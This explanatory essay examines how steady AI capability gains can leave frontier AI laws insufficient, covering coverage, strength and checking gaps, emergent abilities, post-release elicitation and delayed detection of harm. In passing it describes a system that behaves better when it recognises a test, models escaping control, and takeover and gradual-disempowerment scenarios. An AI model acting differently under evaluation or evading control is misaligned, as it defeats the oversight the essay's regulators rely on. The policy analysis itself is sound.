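# Gradual growth in AI capability and how to tell when existing rules are no longer enough

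## What does it mean for AI rules to become insufficient?

Legislators, regulators and companies write rules for artificial intelligence (AI) with particular systems in mind, usually ones already on the market or expected soon. The systems then improve while the rules stay the same. A rule becomes insufficient when it no longer keeps a danger at or below the level its makers were willing to accept.

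A rule can become insufficient abruptly, after a breakthrough, or slowly, as each new model does a little more than the last. In the slow case, there may be no single day when anyone could have seen the rule fail.

### Terms and laws

An AI model is the trained program at the core of a product such as a chatbot. A system is the model plus the parts around it, such as search tools, filters and a user interface. Capability means what a system can do when someone prompts it competently and gives it tools, whether or not anyone uses it that way. A model that could break into a company's network with the right software has that capability even if its developer blocks every such request.

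Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models of their time, so the best models of 2023 would not qualify today. Several laws define the category by training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). California's frontier AI law, SB 53, classifies a general-purpose model as a frontier model if its training compute exceeds 10^26 FLOP, including the original training run and any later fine-tuning (text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

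A capability threshold is a level of ability, set in advance, at which stronger safeguards or rules should apply. For example, a developer might decide before training starts that any model able to guide a novice through making a dangerous virus needs tighter security than earlier models. SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they define and assess their own thresholds, but does not set any itself.

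Nobody can observe an AI model's abilities directly, so people have to choose signs of them. A tripwire is a sign chosen in advance that requires a set response. For example, a developer could promise to halt a release if the model beats trained virologists on a specified laboratory test. A review trigger is a date, event or measurement that requires someone to re-examine a rule, but not necessarily to change it. California's Department of Technology, for instance, must advise the legislature every year on whether the definitions in SB 53 are still appropriate.

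Four laws matter most for frontier models. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training compute passes a set threshold, though the developer can contest this, as Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) explains. Since August 2025, developers of such models have had to evaluate them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). It requires large developers to publish a safety framework describing how they will assess and manage severe risks, and all frontier developers to report critical safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 1, 2027, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins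 California regulating development frontier AI models*. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect the same day and is the first state law to require independent safety audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) says the yearly audits begin on January 1, 2028.

### Three ways to fall short

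Whether a rule is sufficient depends on its purpose. SB 53 concerns "catastrophic risk", which is roughly the risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crim​e that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from its developer's or user's control. If an employer's software turns away qualified applicants, that may well be a scandal, but it is a matter for other laws and doesn't show that SB 53 has become insufficient.

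A rule can fail to serve its purpose in several ways, and an invented example shows how they differ. Suppose a country passes a law requiring companies to test a chatbot before offering it to the public. The company must ask the chatbot a thousand dangerous questions, on topics such as bomb-making and fraud, and show the regulator that it refused to answer at least 990. A few years later, a company builds a system that works for days on its own. It takes a goal on Monday, writes and runs programs, sends emails, spends money, and reports back on Friday.

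A coverage gap occurs when a risky system or activity falls outside a rule. For example, a law on AI systems that chat with the public does not apply to a system that a company uses only in its own offices.

The legislature notices and extends the law to every AI system, whoever uses it. The new system takes the test and refuses to answer 998 of the questions. But the test covers only single questions, and the main danger is that the system could carry out a fraud over a week in two hundred steps, most of which look harmless alone, such as finding a supplier's name or copying the layout of an invoice. The rule now applies to the system but requires too little, which is a strength gap.

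So the legislature amends the law again to require the company to show that its system commits no crimes during week-long tasks. But the regulator has four examiners, each run leaves tens of thousands of lines of records, and a system that can tell it is being tested may behave better than it does elsewhere. This leaves a checking gap, where the rule is strict enough but nobody can verify that the company meets it.

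Older technologies have produced all of these. *Recurring Dilemmas* (Bennett Moses, 2007), a study of why law has trouble with new technology, uses the classroom example of a rule that says "no vehicles in the park". A hover car that flies over the park and is as noisy and dirty as a truck defeats the rule's purpose without breaking its wording. A real example is the US Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, which Congress passed so that copyright owners would be paid for digital copying, which at the time meant copying onto digital tapes. Copying then moved to the internet, which the Act didn't cover, so the owners received nothing under it for most of the copying that followed.

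Nineteenth-century railroads offer a close example of a strength gap. American courts excused railroads from liability for many injuries to their workers, partly on the theory that the workers were best placed to prevent accidents. Once inventors developed power brakes and automatic couplers, the companies that bought the cars were much better placed to prevent accidents than the workers who stood between them, but the old rule gave the companies little reason to pay for the equipment. Of 94,787 new freight cars in 1890, only 16,287 had train brakes. Congress passed a safety law in 1893. As an example of a checking gap, Bennett Moses mentions the argument that bans on drugs in sport cannot last if athletes can use drugs that no laboratory can detect.

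Each kind of gap needs a different repair. A coverage gap calls for a new definition and a strength gap for a new duty, while a checking gap may need no change to the wording, only more staff, better access to the system or a test that nobody has invented yet. Repairs can also make a rule too broad. The park rule bans even a hypothetical "bubble car" that is silent, clean and bounces harmlessly off whatever it hits. The Center for Data Innovation makes the same complaint about frontier AI laws, arguing that a definition that covers models with no catastrophic potential is in effect a tax on their developers.

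### More than the model

Whether existing rules are enough for the week-long worker can change even if its abilities stay the same. If a run costs $50,000, few fraudsters will bother, but at $50 a great many can try, and try again after each failure. Access also matters, because a developer that screens its business customers can cut off a bad one, but nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded. Similarly, a monitor that stops suspicious runs halfway is a strong safeguard on the developer's own servers but does little on a downloaded copy, because the copy's owner can delete it. The risk also depends on how well potential victims protect themselves, for example whether a bank phones to confirm every new payee. And a regulator that hires ten good engineers may close a checking gap without any change to the law.

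All of these can change while capability stays the same, and some of them can make an inadequate rule adequate again. A change in cost alone has made laws ineffective before. Some American states, wanting to protect cattle drovers' use of the open range, once let farmers claim for damage by cattle only if they had put up a proper fence. As Bennett Moses recounts, barbed wire then made it cheap to fence large tracts of land. Farmers did so, and the statutes no longer kept the range open, even though their wording hadn't changed.

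California's SB 53 partly accounts for changing circumstances. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that people can already find in much the same form without an AI model, so whether a given answer counts depends partly on what is available elsewhere. The legislature also anticipated a possible gap in coverage. It found that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time," but it did not say how to tell when that time had come.

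Capability measurements are often the best available evidence of whether a rule is sufficient, but they are not conclusive. A score that is tolerable for an expensive, closely monitored model can be alarming if the model is cheap and available to everyone.

### Two older ideas

The difficulty of regulating a technology at the right moment is older than AI. David Collingridge gave the best-known account of this problem, the dilemma of control (often called the Collingridge dilemma), in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He argued that to avoid a technology's harmful effects, people must know that it has or will have them, and must still be able to change it. Both conditions are seldom met at the same time. Early on, change is easy and nobody knows enough about the harms to justify it, but "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow."

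Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, retells Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 it would have been simple to change how people built and used cars, but impossible to foresee smog or leaded petrol. The harms are now obvious, but the car is very hard to change because other technologies have grown up around it, and changing one means changing many. A technology's effects appear only as people deploy it, scale it up and build it into economic life, as *Social Control of Technological Risks* notes in a later restatement, and this process also makes the technology hard to change.

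Collingridge thought prediction was hopeless and focused instead on making decisions that are easy to correct, where mistakes are found quickly and at little expense and do little damage in the meantime. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that writers who cite the dilemma rarely engage with the rest of his argument, which includes practical advice such as keeping several technical options open and managing how entrenched any one of them becomes.

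Croy has a good objection to the advice. Being able to correct mistakes costs money, and someone has to decide how much to spend. In 1908 nobody could have predicted the petrol car's air pollution or estimated the cost of a programme to monitor it. If prediction is impossible, there is no basis for choosing the correctable path over any other. Croy answers that predictive knowledge comes in degrees. People could forecast the effects of an electric car in 1990 far better than anyone could forecast those of the petrol car in 1908, and most technologies fall somewhere in between, with reliable predictions becoming possible gradually. That seems right, and it is mildly encouraging for AI because each generation of models provides some evidence about the next, though the evidence may come too late for change to be easy.

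The second idea, which lawyers call the pacing problem, is that technology changes faster than the law that governs it, leaving some dangers under outdated rules and others under none. *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011) collects essays on it. Gary Marchant's chapter contrasts exponential growth in fields such as computing and DNA sequencing with legislatures, agencies and courts that, on his evidence, have become slower to react in recent decades. One of the examples does not depend on speed. The US Congress tied clean-air deadlines and duties to a particular ozone standard and made no allowance for a new one, although the same statute required the Environmental Protection Agency to update the standard periodically. Once the agency did so, enforcing the old requirements unaltered would have been absurd, a problem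 that was foreseeable from the statute itself.

In the introduction to the same book, Andrew Askland argues against waiting to regulate a technology until it nears the market, partly because late starters face a steep learning curve and partly because the design may be locked in by then, which is also Collingridge's point. Dickinson (2026) takes nearly the opposite view in *Law Proofing the Future*, arguing that new technology from the printing press to ChatGPT has provoked wonder, then fear, then hasty legislation that protects established firms and soon fails, even though the general tools of the common law (the body of rules that judges build up case by case) were already adequate. This is a useful reminder that other law may cover what one statute misses. The argument is less persuasive for the harms that frontier AI laws address, because courts mostly act after someone has been hurt,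 and a lawsuit is a poor remedy for an attack that has killed thousands.

Bennett Moses is wary of describing law and technology as being in a race, and instead identifies four problems that can arise: a new technology may need its own law, it may be unclear how existing law applies, existing rules may cover too much or too little, or the reason for a rule may have disappeared. Careful drafting only partly helps. A rule that every car must have anti-lock brakes becomes outdated when a new kind of brake replaces them. A rule about stopping distances lasts longer, but it is unfair to the maker of a car that protects people without stopping. A rule as general as "all must act so as to preserve human life" would never become obsolete, but no car maker would change a design because of it.

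Most inventions don't raise these legal problems. The electric can opener required no new law, and slightly faster or cheaper ways of making a product usually don't either. Bennett Moses grants that many such improvements may together change the economy enough to call for new laws, but sets them aside to focus on technologies that raise legal problems simply by existing. Much AI progress consists of such incremental improvements. This year's model is somewhat better than last year's and costs less to run, and no single release resembles the hover car.

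## Why can steady improvement leave no clear point of failure?

A rule might be adequate for the best AI model of 2023. The next model is slightly better at writing software, as is the one after that, and nobody thinks either improvement makes the rule inadequate. Thirty models later, the rule plainly fails to contain the danger, yet no one can name the release at which it stopped working.

Philosophers know this problem as the sorites paradox, from the Greek word for a heap. Removing one grain from a heap of sand leaves a heap, so it seems that repeating this would still leave a heap when only one grain remained. The argument about the rule has the same form. The rule is enough for the first model. If it is enough for one model, it is enough for a slightly more capable one. Therefore it is enough for any model that developers can reach in small steps. This conclusion is absurd, so the second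 premise must fail somewhere, even though every instance of it looks true. Philosophers called epistemicists think the heap ends at an exact grain, but nobody can find out which. Others think there is a range of borderline cases with no exact answer inside it.

Lawmakers add to the vagueness because they rarely state how much risk they will accept. If a legislature said it would accept a one in ten thousand chance of a given disaster each year, the risk would become too high at an exact point, even if that point were hard to find. California's SB 53 specifies how large a catastrophe must be but sets no acceptable probability, so two people who agree on every fact about a model can still disagree about whether the law is sufficient.

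### Lines that work anyway

The law often draws arbitrary lines. Speed limits and ages of majority work well enough, even though a driver at 31 miles an hour is barely more dangerous than one at 30 and nobody matures overnight on an eighteenth birthday. Refusing to draw any line because it could have gone somewhere else is an old and bad argument. In Norse myth, Loki bets his head and loses, but keeps it by arguing that the winner has no right to any part of his neck and that nobody can say where the neck begins.

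This reply seems right but incomplete. A legislature only needs to choose a reasonable point near the true boundary. But anyone can easily measure speed, and 30 miles an hour means much the same this year as last year. A capability threshold may lack both advantages.

Suppose a law imposes extra duties on the developer of any model that scores at least 50% on a test of hacking skill. The score depends on the tools the testers provide and how hard they try to get the model to succeed, and a developer whose model scores 48% has little reason to try harder. The same score can also indicate more danger if the model becomes cheaper to run or available to more people. Training compute is far easier to measure, but it is only a rough proxy for ability.

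Imprecise measurement can also recreate the paradox in practice. Suppose a regulator must review a rule whenever a new model scores clearly higher than the previous one on a test with a five-point margin of error. If every release gains three points, no release triggers a review, even though the models gain thirty points over ten releases. The regulator could avoid this by comparing each new model with the one the rule was written for, as long as the test is still hard enough to tell strong models apart.

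### Smooth inputs and abrupt results

An ability can rise smoothly on the scale that testers use but abruptly on the scale that matters. Suppose a task, such as a long fraud, has 50 steps that must all succeed. If a system completes each step independently with probability p, it completes the whole task with probability p^50.

| Reliability per step | Chance of completing all 50 steps | Task length at which success drops below half |
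|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.001% | 4 steps |
| 90% | 0.5% | 7 steps |
| 95% | 7.7% | 14 steps |
| 99% | 60.5% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 95.1% | 693 steps |

When accuracy on single steps rises from 90% to 99%, the gain is only nine points, but the chance of finishing the task grows more than a hundredfold. The lengths in the last column come from a formula in Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. If a system gets each step right with probability p, the task length at which it succeeds with probability s is ln(s)/ln(p), rounded up. The paper's title refers to how slowing gains on short tests can hide fast growth in the length of task a model can finish.

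If a system's error rate per step starts at 10% and halves every year, its chance of finishing a 50-step task rises from 0.5% to 8% after one year, 28% after two and 53% after three. A regulator who reviewed the rule every three years would find a system that almost never succeeded at one review and succeeded more often than not at the next.

A success rate that looks negligible may already be too high if a criminal can retry easily and failures go unpunished. At 0.5% per attempt, 200 independent attempts give a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

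The formula assumes that errors are independent and that the system never corrects itself, and neither assumption is quite true. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number attached to each, then had them keep a running total as the words appeared one at a time. The task needed no planning or outside knowledge. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first step, but even the best of these fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. Accuracy per step declined as the task went on. The researchers planted mistakes in the record of earlier turns and showed that a model became more likely to err after seeing its own errors. Models that reason before answering did not have this problem, and one of them, GPT-5, could carry out more than 2,100 steps in one go.

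Real systems can therefore do worse or better than the formula. Errors that lead to more errors make long tasks harder. But if a system repairs half of its mistakes, its reliability at each step rises from 90% to 95%, which makes it fifteen times as likely to finish 50 steps.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers have argued about a similar pattern in AI test results since 2022. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models. The paper lists 137 examples, according to *Emergence* (2025), a review of the idea from physics to computer science.

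In 2023 Schaeffer and colleagues replied that the scoring might create the appearance of these jumps. Many tests give credit only for an exact answer, so a model that gets nine digits of a ten-digit number right scores zero, just as a system that completes 49 of 50 steps fails the task. When the researchers switched to scores that changed continuously, performance improved smoothly and predictably. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) recounts that researchers working on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, had already noticed in 2022 that partial credit made the jumps disappear.

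It seems likely that scoring creates some of the sudden jumps in performance and that others are real. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) compared models by pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, instead of by size. On two sets of exam-style questions, performance began to improve only once the loss fell below a certain level. The same threshold appeared with two continuous scores, including the probability the model gave to the correct answer. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt changes in much smaller models too, but *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview, still describes the suddenness as contested.

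A sudden jump in test scores can matter to a regulator even when the scoring method causes it. Partial credit is better for forecasting, but all-or-nothing scoring often reflects the potential harm more closely, because someone with nine correct digits of a ten-digit code still can't open the lock. If Schaeffer and colleagues are right about a dangerous ability, it may appear abruptly but still be predictable, provided that someone measures the underlying skill and knows how it translates into results. But even a finely graded test may show no improvement until the ability starts to appear if Du and colleagues are right.

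### Chess and horses

People who expect gradual progress to produce sudden results often cite chess. According to a popular account, chess programs gained about 50 Elo points (the standard measure of playing strength) every year for 40 years, yet grandmasters went from winning 90% of their games against computers in 2000 to losing 90% ten years later.

The estimate of 50 points a year is about right. The best program on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list gained an average of 54 points a year from 1984 to 2020. But at 50 points a year, the grandmaster's expected score would take about fifteen years to fall from 90% to 10%, not ten. A player who leads by d points has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)), with draws counting as half a win. A 90% score therefore requires a lead of 382 points, and falling to 10% requires a swing of 763 points. After ten years, the grandmaster would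 still score about 34%.

The starting date is also too late. IBM's Deep Blue had already beaten the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, as AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* notes. The top program on the Swedish list in 2000 was rated 2607, which is grandmaster strength. Going by that list, a human rated 2600 would have scored 90% against the best program in about 1993 and 10% in about 2008, though human and computer ratings are only roughly comparable.

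The reversal took about fifteen years, which is fairly quick for a game that people had played for centuries, but it left plenty of time to notice. Whether it counts as sudden depends on the scale. *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018), a post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, describes a disagreement between its author, who saw linear progress in the ratings, and readers who thought that linear gains in Elo were really exponential gains in quality. Both descriptions fit, because each 400 points multiplies the odds of winning by ten. The same progress makes an S-shaped curve when plotted as a grandmaster's expected score.

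The horse example has a similar problem, because the decline was more gradual than it suggests. The story is that engines improved steadily for two centuries and then 90% of American horses disappeared between 1930 and 1950. According to USDA's *Livestock and Livestock Products*, the number of horses and mules on American farms fell by 60% in those years, from 18.9 million to 7.6 million. A fall of nearly 90% took almost four decades, from 25.2 million in 1920 to just under 3 million in 1959. The decline was even in absolute numbers, at between 4.7 and 6.3 million animals in each decade.

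The number of horses and mules rose at every count from 1840 to 1920, while engines kept improving. Anyone who judged the threat to horses by counting them would have seen no sign of it. A regulator who counts only injuries or successful attacks could miss a growing threat from AI in the same way.

### Many tolerable changes

Harm can also build up from many changes that each stay below every threshold. SB 53 counts harm as catastrophic only if the deaths or damage come from a single incident. Two thousand AI-run frauds that cost a million dollars each would do two billion dollars of damage, but none would come close to meeting the law's definition. Other laws cover fraud, but a regulator who looks at one model or one incident at a time may never see the total.

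The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, takes this idea much further. She describes an accumulative path to catastrophe, in which smaller disruptions weaken institutions and markets until a shock causes an irreversible collapse. Most writing about AI and human extinction instead imagines a decisive event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. In Kasirzadeh's example, set in 2040, years of AI-driven manipulation, surveillance, unemployment and security breaches have worn down public trust and economic stability. A cyberattack on power grids across three continents then sets off market crashes, riots and wars that governments can no longer contain. Kasirzadeh compares the process to greenhouse gas emissions, which seem minor individually but add up to a significant total.

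One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh answers that today's world is far more connected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that disruption spreads fast, but much weaker evidence that societies cannot recover, since most of those economies recovered.

Another objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh replies that recognising the complexity helps people design better monitoring, but leaves open where the critical thresholds lie and what the early warning signs would be. A legislator who accepts the argument would therefore have good reason to monitor these harms but little idea of which findings should cause alarm.

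*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that humanity could permanently lose control of its future without any sudden jump in AI capability or any AI system seeking power. Economies and governments serve people partly because they need people to work, pay taxes and buy things. That need fades as AI replaces human labour and judgement. A government with large revenues from AI, for example, has less reason to listen to its citizens. Each step can make sense on its own, because a firm that keeps humans in charge of its decisions may lose to one that doesn't. Output might grow throughout, which would hide the change from anyone watching ordinary economic figures. The paper suggests tracking measures such as AI's share of the economy and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. Which tipping points matter is an open research question.

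The critique *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* finds much of this unconvincing. It argues that people would still own capital when wages disappeared, and governments could tax whatever AI systems earned. It also doubts that the few dozen people who run the leading governments and AI companies would lose power if their AI advisers told them the truth. Unless the AI systems themselves have the wrong aims, it argues, the more likely result is that a small elite ends up with nearly all the power.

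Kulveit and colleagues partly answer the point about taxes by arguing that redistribution makes citizens dependent on a state that no longer depends on them. That is a serious worry for most people, but it does little to explain how the elite would lose power too. Even if the elite kept power, rules that let a few dozen people take control of everything would be inadequate by most citizens' standards.

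The critique's more important objection for rule-makers is that people can respond to a slow problem as it emerges, when they will understand it better and have more capable AI to help. This may well be true, but it assumes they will recognise the problem while they can still do something about it, which Collingridge thought seldom happens.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both scenarios include only feedback that makes things worse. Societies also resist new technologies, and major conflict over AI could slow, redirect or reverse its spread. This is a fair criticism of any scenario in which people slide into disaster without resisting. If Jedlička is right, protest may reveal that a rule is inadequate long before any statistic does, but only if people notice a change and dislike it.

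Some evidence suggests that users may not dislike AI conversations that could distort their beliefs, values or actions. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs of this risk. The most common severe problem, a risk of distorting the user's picture of reality, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. A service with 100 million conversations a day could still have tens of thousands of such cases.

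In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, moderate or severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers don't know why, and the mix of people giving ratings may have changed. Users rated these cases more favorably than average, so complaints would be a poor way to find them. The study concerns individuals and offers little evidence about whether humanity is losing control, but it found a small, possibly growing harm that many of those affected seem to like.

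### Jumps and plateaus

Not everyone accepts that AI progress is gradual. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, an essay on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, accepts that some measures of AI rise smoothly but still expects critical thresholds. Its main comparison is to nuclear fission, where a little more uranium can turn a reaction that dies out into one that runs away, because each neutron then leads to slightly more than one new neutron on average instead of slightly less. Similarly, human brains resemble chimpanzee brains but are three or four times larger, and only humans have been to the moon. AI might cross such a threshold when it gains a missing ability, such as better long-term memory, or when AI systems begin to build better AI systems.

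The comparison shows that such thresholds are possible but, as the essay admits, gives no way to locate them. Physicists could calculate the critical point for uranium, but nobody has a comparable theory of intelligence.

Progress could also stall and then resume quickly. In *Future AI Progress Might Not Be Linear. Policymakers Should Be Prepared* (2024), Anton Leicht warned that a plateau would make politicians complacent and discredit those who had predicted danger. Meanwhile, computing power would keep getting cheaper and businesses would keep building AI into their work, so the next advance could spread much faster than the last. No plateau has occurred yet, but the argument doesn't depend on when one comes.

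Even a regular trend can contain a jump that is hard to interpret. AI Impacts found no jump in the chess ratings as large as ten years of normal progress, but it did find a 2008 jump equal to about four years' progress. A strong new program topped the list that year, and the Swedish association also moved some programs to faster computers. Anyone relying on the ratings for warning would have had to separate the effect of better programs from that of faster hardware.

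For rule-makers, the main danger of gradual progress is delay. They have time to amend a rule, but no particular release forces them to do it. Fixed review dates and comparisons with an old baseline help reduce this risk. If progress comes in jumps, last year's results are a poor guide, and safeguards have to be ready before the evidence for them is complete. The same is true when smooth progress leads to an abrupt result, such as the 50-step fraud, but testers can anticipate that result if they measure performance on the individual steps.

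Kasirzadeh recommends combining central control of the most advanced systems, in case of a decisive event, with a network of bodies that monitor different sectors and share data, in case harms accumulate. Leicht would put less effort into predicting progress or writing detailed rules and more into giving regulators the staff, access and tools to follow the field. That advice is sound whether progress comes smoothly or in jumps. But regulators who spot a gap in the rules also need the legal power to close it, or they will have to wait for a legislature to act.

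## Why is the gap usually recognised only afterwards?

Even a regulator with the power to close a gap has to notice it first, and there are good reasons why regulators tend to notice late. Those reasons are easy to misjudge in hindsight, because warnings look much clearer after a disaster than they did at the time.

### A finished model can still improve

After a developer tests a model, publishes the results and releases it, people find ways to do more with it, even if the developer never updates it. They write better prompts, connect it to a web browser, or fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on a special task. They also build scaffolds, which are programs that split a job into steps and pass the results between copies of the model. *The Elicitation Game* notes that people have often drawn hidden abilities out of models in these ways, sometimes long after release.

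Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, made an early estimate of how much enhancing a model after training improves it. They expressed the gain in terms of the extra training compute that would have produced the same improvement. If a model trained with compute C and then enhanced performs as well as an unenhanced model trained with compute C′, the gain is C′/C. Toolformer, for example, was a small model that researchers had fine-tuned to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine. It beat GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge and mathematics, although GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train, so the gain was more than 20.

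Most of the techniques in the survey improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and some more than a twentyfold increase. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training, and sometimes less than 0.01%. For GPT-4, whose training compute cost an estimated $50 million, 0.01% would be $5,000.

These figures are rough, because Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and relied on results from other papers. A calculator helps with little besides arithmetic, whereas more training tends to help with everything. Developers now build many of the older tricks into their products, so the scores that regulators see already reflect their effect.

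Newer measurements show that testers could miss a model's abilities by stopping it too early. Testers usually limit a model's work by setting a budget in tokens, the chunks of text that a model reads and writes. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the company Irregular tried much larger budgets than usual on hacking tasks. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, models solved about 8% of the institute's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Older models had gained little from extra budget because they lost track of what they were doing. The average run at the full budget cost about $10, so almost anyone could afford to use the abilities that a shorter test could miss.

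The benefit of more inference compute varies a great deal between tasks. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) compared the compute budgets typical of published tests with larger ones, averaging over six models.

| Test | Typical budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
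| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The mathematics result comes from only 12 problems, so the gain is between one and two extra solutions. The scoring was also generous. A model could submit up to 999 answers in a run and got credit if any of them was right. That would be too lenient for an exam, but it is fair for hacking, where an attacker can tell when an attempt has worked. On a separate set of 71 hacking challenges, all ten models that AISI tested were still improving at 50 million tokens, so the testers had not found the limit of any of them.

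Test results also depend on how hard the testers try to bring out a model's abilities. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites a forecasting study in which Claude Sonnet 3.5 scored 33% on a coding test with little such effort and 62.2% with more. A model that a regulator cleared last year may also become more capable because of one released this year. In the 72 runs that *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) describes, strong models wrote scaffolds for weaker ones, which then did much better on puzzles about deception and who believes what. The strong model worked out the structure of the puzzles once and wrote it into the scaffold. This worked less well where the reasoning could not be reduced to rules.

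Developers try to anticipate such improvements, but they cannot test everything. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that a good scaffold spreads freely once someone has worked out how to build it, and that some improvements depend on things a developer doesn't have, such as a government's secret knowledge of software flaws. They suggest asking what a person with given resources could get out of the model in a given time, rather than looking for the model's limit. That question is more manageable, but the answer will go out of date as computing gets cheaper.

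### Harm takes time to surface

A dangerous ability may do no visible damage for years. Once damage appears, a victim still has to report it and somebody has to trace it to its cause. Some of the best-documented examples come from environmental health. In the 1980s, when scientists feared that acid rain was harming American forests, Congress authorised a ten-year research programme. Hansen and Tickner report in *The precautionary principle and false alarms* that the programme's 1996 assessment found no known damage to most forests, but did find damage to high-altitude spruce and fir forests in the East.

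Hansen and Tickner also discuss mobile phones. Early reviewers could say little about the effects of using a phone for more than ten years, because many chronic diseases take a long time to develop. They point out that a lack of evidence of harm is easily mistaken for evidence of safety.

AI harms may not take as long to appear, but they can be hard to trace. Someone defrauded with a convincing invoice may not know that a model wrote it, and a company that has lost money may prefer not to disclose it. Under SB 53, developers can report only the incidents they discover, and the developer of a downloadable model may never learn how people use it.

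A fixed delay in discovering incidents matters more when the problem is growing. If harmful incidents double every year and each takes two years to be discovered, the rate a regulator sees is a quarter of the current one. The models involved in the visible cases will also be two years old, so a rule designed around those cases may already be out of date. In general, if incidents double every T years and take D years to be discovered, the true rate is 2^(D/T) times the visible rate. A sudden rise in reports doesn't prove that incidents have suddenly increased, since it may only mean that people have started looking for them.

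### Getting used to it

People may also stop noticing a change that is easy to see. Two large studies support this, though both are about climate change rather than AI.

*Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception of climate change* (Moore, Obradovich and colleagues, 2019) analysed 2.18 billion Twitter posts sent from the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016. For each county and week, it compared the temperature with the average for the same week in 1981–1990 and counted the posts about weather. Unusual cold and unusual humid heat made people post more about the weather. But the effect faded where the same conditions kept returning, and disappeared after about five years. People seemed to judge the weather against what they had experienced two to eight years earlier.

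The unusual weather still bothered people, however. Even after five to ten years of it, their posts on other subjects were gloomier while it lasted. The researchers then applied this moving baseline to a scenario with high greenhouse gas emissions. Despite rapid warming, Americans would find about a quarter of the years this century cooler than they expected. Moore and colleagues caution that they studied only average temperatures, and that storms or floods may be harder to get used to.

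How much change people notice depends on how fast it happens as well as how far back they remember. If a town warms by 0.05°C a year and its residents compare the weather with five years earlier, they perceive only a quarter of a degree of warming, which is easily lost in ordinary variation. AI has changed so much in five years that people making the same comparison would be constantly surprised. The finding therefore seems more relevant to slow harms, such as the loss of public trust that Kasirzadeh describes, than to AI's most prominent abilities.

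The way data is presented also affects how people perceive gradual change. *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change*, published by Liu, Snell and colleagues in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025, reports a set of experiments on this. In the main one, 799 participants read about a fictional town with a lake where people skated in winter. Half saw a graph of average winter temperatures from 1939 to 2019, and the others saw a graph of whether the lake had frozen each year. The researchers generated the graphs in pairs with equally strong trends.

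On a scale of 1 to 10, the temperature group rated the impact of climate change on the town 6.6 on average, and the lake group rated it 7.5. The lake group even thought that temperatures had risen more, although only the temperature group had seen any. With real data from five lakes, the averages were 6.7 and 7.8. A follow-up with 398 people suggested a reason. Neither graph contained a sudden shift, but 73% of the people who saw the yes-or-no graph thought theirs did, compared with 56% of those who saw temperatures.

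These differences are modest, and they are in opinions people gave straight after looking at a graph, without having to decide anything. Still, they suggest that a regulator who wants attention should publish plain facts, such as whether any model can complete a 50-step fraud, alongside the average scores. But this may lead people to believe in a breaking point that never existed.

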